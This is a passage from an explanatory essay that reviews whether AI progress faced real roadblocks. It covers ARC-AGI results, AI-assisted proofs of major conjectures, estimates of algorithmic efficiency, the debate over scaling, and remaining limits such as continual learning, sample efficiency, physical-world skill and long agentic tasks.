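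The scores may overstate how well models handle unfamiliar tasks. A developer can have a model invent millions of ARC-like puzzles, check the solutions and train on them, until few of the hidden tasks are new to it. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives evidence that Gemini 3 saw a lot of ARC data in training. ARC tasks represent colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt doesn't explain which number stands for which colour, but Gemini 3 correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. Exposure to ARC data may not fully explain the scores, though, because the hidden tasks were different from the public ones, and GPT-4o, which had presumably read about ARC too, got 5%.

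### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of 135 simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the controls, the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by pressing buttons and watching what happens. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers made the hidden games unlike the 25 public ones.

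This also makes it a test of learning about causes. The player can't learn what a button does by watching a still screen, so the player has to press it, guess a rule and test the guess.

The score compares the number of actions the system takes on a level, a, with the number a typical successful person takes, h:

level score = (h / a)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A system that takes fewer actions than the person can get slightly more than 100% on a level, but the score for a whole game can't go above 100%. Later levels count for more.

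At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The squaring makes low scores look worse than they are, but a score this low still means that the model failed to finish most levels. The test stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least 4%.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published days later, reports that the official test deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The test also deleted the oldest moves when the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many tokens.

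ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden games under the standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% under the standard conditions and 100% when it could keep its reasoning, as Faisal reports, and Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2%.

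The higher figures are better evidence of whether AI can do this. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly, and keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hints about the games. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings like this if the developer reports them along with the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores achieved with software written specifically for these games would be less relevant. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

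### How well do people do?

The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, among the 25 public games, all ten people finished the easiest, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest. Across all 25, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

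A score of 100% means finishing every level about as efficiently as the typical person who finished it. That is well beyond what an average person does, since OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score counts actions inside the game and leaves out what the model learned beforehand. Chollet's definition of efficiency includes prior knowledge and experience, so the score doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra learns as efficiently as a person in his full sense. The score also leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $342 a game. The foundation paid its testers about $130 for a 90-minute session in which they tried several games, plus $5 for each game they finished.

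ARC Prize found that Astra played by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for the state of the board. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. The model's success with symbols supports his view. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, it learned to write them in its own notes, whereas Marcus had recommended adding separate machinery for them. He also said the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

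There is some evidence that the ability isn't limited to OpenAI's model or to the largest budgets. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model running on one graphics chip for nine hours. It tried short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Nobody had trained it on the test games. Language models had also begun to beat the median person at Earthborne Rangers, a board game unrelated to ARC.

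The claim that AI can't solve unfamiliar puzzles has therefore failed on every version of the test that Chollet and his colleagues have released. But the *ARC-AGI-3* report maintains that pretrained models without reasoning still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so Chollet seems to have been right about the methods of 2019. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test what the organisers call the invention gap, the ability to create new ideas and not just apply known ones.

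### Can models produce new ideas?

Many critics have said that language models only recombine what they have read. Patel raised what was then a good question in 2023, when he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that had memorised so much human knowledge hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery.

Mathematics is a good test of the claim because a famous open problem has no published solution to copy and a computer can check every step of a proof. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades.

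In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus when you average over time as well as space. The proof also settles two other central problems in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, which mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and had it written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, the next day.

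The mathematician Christopher Sogge stated the conjecture. Over the following years, other people worked out which results would follow from it, and this gave it much of its importance. OpenAI credits its models with the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, came a month later. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, which is about 130 more than the true number, 78,498. Roughly, the hypothesis is that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

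Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. The human contribution was larger in this case. Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The first version took 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), and a 76,000-line version followed within a week.

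Models have solved problems that had defeated the best mathematicians for decades. Someone could still say that these proofs only recombine known mathematics, but in a sense every proof does, including those by people, since it gets from accepted axioms to a theorem by accepted steps. The objection is meaningful only if it implies that models will fail at something people can do, and the natural prediction was that they would fail at these long-unsolved problems.

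A narrower version of the claim still holds, because in all these cases people had already stated the problem precisely and a computer could check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best under these conditions. A model can train on millions of reliably graded problems, and when it attempts an open one, a computer can reliably reject thousands of failed attempts. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize organisers similarly concluded that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them.

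The proofs are much weaker evidence about which questions a model would choose to study, or whether it could come up with a concept as useful as the zeta function, which Riemann was studying when he made his conjecture. They also provide little evidence about fields where testing an idea takes a slow or expensive experiment. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method, and they did far worse than people had.

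## Did scaling remove these obstacles, or did new methods?

People often confuse the prediction that deep learning will get past an obstacle with the narrower prediction that today's methods will get past it with more compute. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that neural networks would learn to plan was right, but there is much less support for the prediction that the language models of 2022 only had to be larger. Large ordinary models still failed almost all the disguised Blocksworld problems in 2024, and scores rose sharply with reasoning models.

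### What removed each obstacle

The table sorts the obstacles by which of four kinds of change overcame them. "More compute" means developers ran a known algorithm at a larger scale, and "new combination" means they joined known parts in a new way. "New algorithm" means they changed what the program calculates, and "new training" means they changed what a network is trained on or rewarded for. Most successes involved several of these changes, so each verdict names the one that seems to have mattered most.

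| Obstacle | Verdict | Reason | Disputed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | More compute | Deep Blue ran a decades-old kind of search on much faster hardware | No |
| Go | New combination | AlphaGo joined search to networks that judged positions | Partly: Sutton credits computation |
| Poker | New algorithm | Faster chess-style search would still have failed | No |
| Stratego | New algorithm | Ataraxos beat the top player with 1/500 of DeepNash's compute | No |
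| StarCraft II | New combination | AlphaStar needed imitation, self-play and a league together | Partly: the league's exploiters could count as new training |
| Dota 2 | More compute | OpenAI Five used a 2017 algorithm and no hierarchy | Partly: people designed its rewards and some of its strategy |
| Common sense | New training, then more compute | Pretraining on text raised Winograd scores, and larger models fixed most later failures | Yes: GPT-4 also trained on images |
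| Planning in disguised problems | New training | Reasoning models succeeded where larger ordinary models had failed | No |
| ARC-AGI-1 | New training | GPT-4o got 5% and a preview of o3 got 75.7% | Partly: o3 had practised on the public tasks |
| Games without instructions | New training, with more compute | The best models reason at length and keep notes | Yes: pretraining improved too |
| Open problems in mathematics | New training, with more compute | Models can practise on answers that a computer checks | Yes: OpenAI stresses pretraining |

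Neural networks overcame nine of these eleven obstacles, all but chess and poker. Dota 2 is the only one of the nine for which running a known algorithm with more compute seems to have been nearly enough. The count is rough, since one could split or merge the rows, but the prediction about deep learning has clearly done much better than the prediction about compute alone.

The answer is least certain for mathematics. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki reports that groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model whose pretraining loss was about 0.76, down from about 0.91 for GPT-4. That fits his view that other techniques mostly make use of what pretraining provides. But developers were also expanding reinforcement learning during those years, so the timing can't show which one produced the results.

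### Measuring a better method in units of compute

Researchers compare the effects of better methods and greater scale by measuring how much compute a better method saves. If a model from last year needed 10²⁴ operations to reach some score and a new one needs 2 × 10²³, the efficiency gain is fivefold. To estimate a trend, they pick a score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and measure how fast that compute fell.

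Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with five times as much physical compute as last year, using methods that are three times as efficient. Its effective compute has grown 15-fold, so the model should perform about as well as one trained with last year's methods on 15 times last year's compute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the physical compute used in the largest training runs grows about 5× a year and that efficiency improves 2× to 6× a year. Multiplied together, these rates would make effective compute grow 10× to 30× a year.

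Other estimates of the efficiency gain vary far more. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for fixed performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central figure of 6×, with a range from 1× to 50×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate. The lowest, 1.57×, comes from small-model experiments in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026).

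The next table combines each estimate with 5× growth in physical compute. The last column gives physical compute's share of the total growth on a logarithmic scale, which is log 5 divided by the log of the total.

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Share from physical compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 7.9× | 78% |
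| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8× | 14× | 61% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 30× | 47% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 50× | 41% |
| MIRI | 60× | 300× | 28% |

So scaling might account for anywhere from little more than a quarter to more than three quarters of a year's progress. The estimates don't all measure the same thing, though. Patel and Han measured only pretraining, while MIRI's figure concerns how few resources later models need to match earlier ones, which they can do partly by learning from the earlier models' answers.

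The data are also limited. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

A deeper problem with using this measure to decide whether scaling would have been enough is that anyone who gives a finite figure has already assumed it eventually would. The efficiency gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a score divided by the compute the new one needs. If the old method could never reach that score, as in a strict roadblock, the gain is infinite.

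For some skills, that assumption seems reasonable. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on certain science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more training compute. On those tests, reinforcement learning reduced the compute needed for progress and may not have removed a strict roadblock. Byrnes, who reviewed the evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), doubts that reinforcement learning's contribution can be expressed as efficiency at all.

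### A method whose value grows with scale

Physical compute and efficiency may not be separate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of the efficiency gains made from 2012 to 2023, which an earlier study had estimated at about 22,000-fold. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made the newest design 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of network with a memory. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped.

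The team then trained models of different sizes. The advantage of the Transformer, the design based on self-attention that nearly all language models now use, grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The scaling law explains how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable loss is a·C^(−p) for the old design and b·C^(−q) for the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p. If the new design uses compute C and the old one needs g times as much to match it, then

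b·C^(−q) = a·(gC)^(−p)

g = (a/b)^(1/p) · C^(q/p − 1)

With made-up exponents of p = 0.08 and q = 0.10, g grows as C^0.25. A developer who adopts the new design and then uses 10,000 times as much compute will see its measured efficiency advantage grow tenfold, even if nobody invents anything else.

Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold:

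- 352× from replacing LSTMs with an early form of the Transformer
- 3.7× from training on more data relative to the size of the network, the change that produced Chinchilla
- 2.6× from everything else they counted.

The two changes whose value depends on compute account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that the remaining 2.6× gain is only about 9% a year.

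The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Compared with LSTMs, a series of ever larger Transformers that use a technique called mixture of experts becomes about 63% more efficient each year. Compared with Transformers that lack the technique, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its measured rate of progress is zero.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that an earlier version of the paper projected its results across five orders of magnitude of compute. The total is also lower than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5.

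Even if the numbers are right, they don't show that progress requires scaling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that because laboratories were scaling up, they may have looked for methods that work well at large scale. With fixed budgets, they might have found other methods that make better use of small training runs.

### Better data and bigger budgets

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of published model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

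They don't conclude that the designs were unimportant. Better designs allowed developers to run much larger networks on many more chips without training becoming unstable, and small experiments show little of that benefit. Carefully chosen text may also matter less at large scale, because a big network loses little when some of its training data is poor.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives the strongest case for scale. It compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Compute explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. The compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the field had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Methods mattered more for small models. Among the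 main developers, the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold.

The 5,000-fold figure is probably too high for the field's leading models, because the comparison starts with Llama 2 70B even though the stronger GPT-4 was already out. It also ends with GPT-4.5, an ordinary language model, so it provides little evidence about reasoning models, which were at the centre of the public argument by then.

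### Was deep learning "hitting a wall"?

In a March 2022 essay for the magazine Nautilus, a year before GPT-4 came out, Marcus argued that deep learning was hitting a wall. *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026) identifies two later waves of such claims, one in late 2024 and one in 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed many people.

The claims of late 2024 had the best evidence. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. Lovely discussed both reports in *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* (2024) and noted that Sutskever had an interest in saying this because his new company had far less money than its rivals.

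Figures published two years later support the reports. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Orion, released as GPT-4.5, reached about 0.876, a drop less than half as large. The table gives more of these losses, along with scores on Anthropic's capability index. The numbers come from Kaplan, as reported in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) on the Japanese site oaoage.

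| Model | Type | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Ordinary | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 0.902 | 149 |

Better pretraining still helped, with GPT-4.5 scoring 10 points above GPT-4o, but reinforcement learning and longer thinking gave o3 more than twice that gain. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from training done after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

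Longer thinking also had a precedent in poker. Noam Brown, who co-created Libratus and later joined OpenAI, told a TED audience in 2024 that 20 seconds of thought per hand had helped a poker program as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But longer thinking also costs money. OpenAI charged six times as much for o1-preview as for GPT-4o, and each further increase in o1's scores required multiplying the compute again.

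### Why both sides claimed the turn to reasoning

Supporters of deep learning could argue that it never hit a wall. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argues that pretraining is only one part of building a model, and that the other parts were still improving. Lovely compares progress to a relay race, in which each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as another takes over. Reasoning models are still neural networks and use a lot of compute. Sutskever said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

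Sceptics could reply that this supports their view that making models larger was not enough. If it had been, OpenAI would not have needed a new kind of training, and GPT-4.5 would have beaten o3.

Both sides are right about the claims they defend. Deep learning as a whole had not stopped improving, but larger pretraining runs had become a poor way to improve models further. Judging by GPT-4.5, this limit on pretraining was closer to a practical roadblock than a strict one.

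Scale also helped make the new training possible. The training works only on problems a model can sometimes solve, so the pretrained model has to be fairly good already. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Scaling came first, then the new method, then more scaling, as developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning once it worked.

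Pretraining also recovered, as shown by the sevenfold speed-up that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the same data to support the claim in its title. The data do rule out a permanent plateau at the 2024 level, regardless of whether larger runs or better methods ended the slow period.

Marcus has since put more weight on financial arguments. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that training is too expensive, profits are elusive and the models are unreliable. He allows that the models may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He could be right about the investments even if the models face no roadblock.

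### What counts as a current method?

The thesis that there are no roadblocks is very hard to refute if "current methods" includes whatever researchers do next with neural networks. Its supporters can answer any failure by saying that the right kind of training hasn't been developed yet, and when it is, they can count the success as a win for deep learning.

If "current methods" means the methods in use when someone made the claim, several roadblocks were probably real. Chess-style search could not have handled hidden information, however fast the computer. The evidence on planning and ARC-AGI-1 is weaker, because nobody trained an ordinary language model with a thousand times more compute. But ordinary models had made so little progress on either that a new method was more likely to work.

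The obstacles for language models were also short-lived. About two years passed between the first PlanBench paper and o1-preview, and five years between Chollet's test and o3. A forecaster who said in 2022 that planning needed a new kind of training would have been right, but badly wrong to conclude that it was decades away.

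## Which claimed roadblocks remain?

As of December 2026, critics still regularly list five abilities as missing: learning on the job, learning from little experience, handling the physical world, working for a long time without supervision, and doing original research. These are harder to train for than puzzles or toy planning problems. For most of them, practice is scarce or slow, or no program can grade the result.

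### Continual learning

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training without forgetting earlier knowledge. Patel (2025) called its absence a "huge huge problem" that June. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips to post, and he rated the models 5 out of 10. He thought a model might start out better than an average person at many tasks, but the models he used didn't improve with practice. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked.

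Users could only teach a model by rewriting its instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one longer written instructions. The argument applies to models of any size, since a larger model starts out more capable but still doesn't improve with experience on the job. Patel saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing designs, and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does.

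Developers could keep adjusting a model's parameters while it works, but a network uses the same parameters for many different things, so learning one can overwrite another. A network with only two parameters shows how:

prediction = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

Suppose the network has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, so it correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). A new example then requires the answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Training changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero and w₂ has no effect on the error. When w₁ reaches 3, the new answer is right, but the old input now gives 4. Training on both examples together would find w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which give the right answer for both. Training on the new example alone won't, because nothing penalises the network for getting the old one wrong.

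The usual remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples in with the new ones. OpenAI Five played a fifth of its practice games against past versions of itself for this reason. A language model that learned from trillions of tokens would have to revisit a large sample of them whenever it learned something new. It would also need a way to avoid passing on what it learned from one customer, including secrets, to others.

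One option is to retrain often. A co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replying to Patel, described developers adding a round of training every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom accepts that monthly retraining on successful coding sessions might produce very powerful coding agents, but denies that this is continual learning. A monthly update would be too slow for an assistant that needs to remember on Tuesday what a client said on Monday.

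Written notes avoid the problem of forgetting because they don't change the model's parameters. A model can learn a pattern without any training, from examples in its context, which is the text it can see at that moment. This is called in-context learning. For example, after Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of a draft, the model's next suggestions were good, but it had lost this understanding by the next session. To keep what it learned, a model can save notes to a file and read them later. When the context fills up, it can replace the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction.

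Contexts fill up quickly. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, and an office worker who reads and writes 20,000 words a day gets through that many in under eight weeks. Summaries also lose information. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

Notes can mislead a model too. According to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Kimi K2.5 treated notes at the start of its context as important even when they were irrelevant, while Claude ignored an irrelevant one. This may be why a lasting memory hurt Kimi in the Poker Arena tournaments and made no difference to Claude. The post predicts that models will use notes better as they become more intelligent, especially if developers train them to do so. The newsletter Interconnects also calls the problem Patel described "a systems problem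 rather than a learning problem". It argues that, perhaps by 2027, a model with well-organised access to someone's files could adapt quickly enough without changing its parameters.

Some results from 2026 support this. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could keep its own reasoning, and the newest models get better at the board game Earthborne Rangers with practice. But these tests take hours or days, and what a model learns from a game may fit into a few pages. Patel, by contrast, wanted to know whether an AI video editor would understand his channel as well as a human editor after six months.

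Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that experience should ideally change the model itself, not just add to its notes, and that nobody had yet found a way to do this. DeepMind's AlphaZero had kept building on what it had learned, but only in games, which are much simpler than the real world.

Researchers have since had models edit parameters directly. Daily Baltic's *AI model repairs weaker system by changing a fraction of its weights* (2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra examined a small model that kept getting stuck on reasoning tasks. Astra rewrote 131,072 of the small model's roughly 800 million parameters, and the small model's score on a maths test rose sixfold.

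In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model with 27 billion parameters use its own graded answers to look for the cause of its mistakes and rewrite the parameters responsible. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. It also repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged, raising the copy's accuracy on image tests from 7% to 70%. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or broke themselves, so the ability seems to depend on scale.

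These edits are closer to repairing a model than to teaching it something new. The small model that Astra fixed already had the necessary ability, but a fault was blocking it. The model in Fan and colleagues' experiment needed graded answers, which few jobs provide. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a model has to stay frozen once training ends.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's Sholto Douglas expected a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem was easier than it seemed. They were largely right about tasks that last a few hours, but there is much less evidence that they were right about jobs that last months.

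### Sample efficiency

A sample-efficient learner needs little experience to reach a given level of skill. Yarrow Bouchard argues in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) that general intelligence requires fast learning, and that current systems learn far too slowly. AlphaStar practised StarCraft II for 60,000 years of game time. Bouchard deliberately overestimates human practice by supposing that professionals play 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which is about 23 years of play. AlphaStar still needed over 2,500 times as much. For a professional with a more realistic 10,000 hours of practice, the ratio is about 53,000.

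Children also learn to talk from far fewer words than language models train on. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 73 million by the age of ten. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is about 14,000 times as many. This comparison slightly overstates the child's advantage, because Chinchilla also learned far more facts than any ten-year-old knows.

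Bouchard gives several reasons why developers can't simply supply the extra experience. The data for many skills doesn't exist. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations, and some factory tools appear in few videos or none. Many jobs also keep changing, so a slow learner is always out of date. Bouchard also points to physical limits, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a second scale-up of reinforcement learning as large as the one developers had already done would take about five times the electricity the world generates in a year and a million data centres.

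The shortage of data is the strongest of these reasons. Ord's calculation is about scaling an existing method, but methods improve. For example, Ataraxos learned Stratego from one-thirtieth as many games as DeepNash did three years earlier. At that rate, closing a 2,500-fold gap would take about seven years, although one board game is weak evidence for a trend.

Bouchard also argued that language models barely generalise, and asked why they had not produced one correct, novel idea in any field. Within a year they had proved famous open conjectures, so the objection about novel ideas has failed.

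Defenders of current methods can also object to the comparison with AlphaStar. A language model learns slowly during training and then quickly from its context, and a person who takes up a new game also relies on earlier learning. If only experience with the new task counts, the best models are already good learners, as their ARC-AGI-3 results show.

No model has yet mastered a deep game through in-context learning, and GPT-6 Astra plays StarCraft II far below AlphaStar's level. Models seem to learn the basics of a small game about as fast as people, but people can keep improving for years.

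Another reply is that people have also been pretrained, by evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. This must be part of the explanation, but evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 750 megabytes. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution also didn't prepare people to use office software. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that laboratories were paying for practice environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

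Evolution more plausibly gave people a better way of learning, along with some useful instincts. If so, the reply supports much of the critics' case, since they think AI lacks such a way of learning.

People don't learn more efficiently than models because they have more computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's June essay, estimates that a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, half the number used to train Chinchilla. He still regards models' poor sample efficiency as a matter of degree and expects developers to get around it. They can build huge numbers of practice tasks, and once one model has learned a job, every copy of it can do it too.

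A model that needs 2,500 times as much practice as a person may still be worth training if 10,000 copies will then do the same work. This approach suits jobs that many workers do in much the same way and that developers can simulate. It helps much less with learning to work with a new colleague or an unusual client, because only a few days of relevant experience exist.

### The physical world

LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models. A world model predicts what will happen if a system takes a particular action:

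next state = f(current state, action)

A robot with a good world model could predict the results of several actions and choose the best, without dropping a glass to learn that it breaks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun still considered large language models a dead end in July 2026.

LeCun argues that most of the world is harder to predict than text. A language model can list every possible next token and give each a probability. Nobody can do that for video, because even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Predicting the average of all plausible next frames produces a blur. LeCun therefore wants networks to predict a compressed description of the next scene that leaves out details that don't matter, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

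IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a talk LeCun gave in Seoul in October. He said language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. But he said no robot could yet do a job without being trained for it, and no company had built a car that could drive itself anywhere, though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice.

Hassabis agrees that AGI needs world models but disagrees that language models are a dead end. He thinks large models trained on text, images and video will be a key part of any AGI, and possibly all of it. DeepMind's video generator, Veo, can produce a realistic scene lasting 10 or 20 seconds, which he takes as evidence that it has learned something about how liquids and objects behave. That inference is reasonable, though he admits that Veo's physics is not completely accurate. A video can also look right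 to a viewer without being accurate enough for a robot to rely on when pouring a drink.

The newest robot results are better than LeCun's argument would suggest. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is hard to explain if language models are a dead end for understanding the physical world. But it still failed in 39 episodes, and a simulator leaves out worn joints, slippery floors and people who get in the way.

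Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports a test on real production lines at Mercedes-Benz, where a humanoid picked and packed car parts with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, where the parts and their positions vary much less than the contents of a kitchen. If the rate applies to each part, a robot that handles 500 parts in a shift would fail on about 20, which a person would then have to handle.

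Driverless cars have much more real-world experience. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo's cars give over half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The claim that AI can't drive safely in traffic therefore no longer holds, at least on the streets where Waymo operates.

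Self-driving cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A teenager with a week of lessons would probably know not to drive around the police, but those lessons are only the last part of the teenager's training, after sixteen years' experience of roads, people and uniforms.

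LeCun's evidence therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that physical skills lag well behind skill with words, and that data about physical actions is much scarcer than text. But performance is rising with methods he expected to fail, and none of these results shows a plateau.

### Long unsupervised work

An agent is a model that takes many actions, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages, to finish a job. Its errors compound, as they do in a long Tower of Hanoi. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the job, it has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step job and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing a 1,000-step job. This looks like a reason scaling can't produce a reliable worker, since a job ten times as long requires an error rate about ten times lower for the same chance of success.

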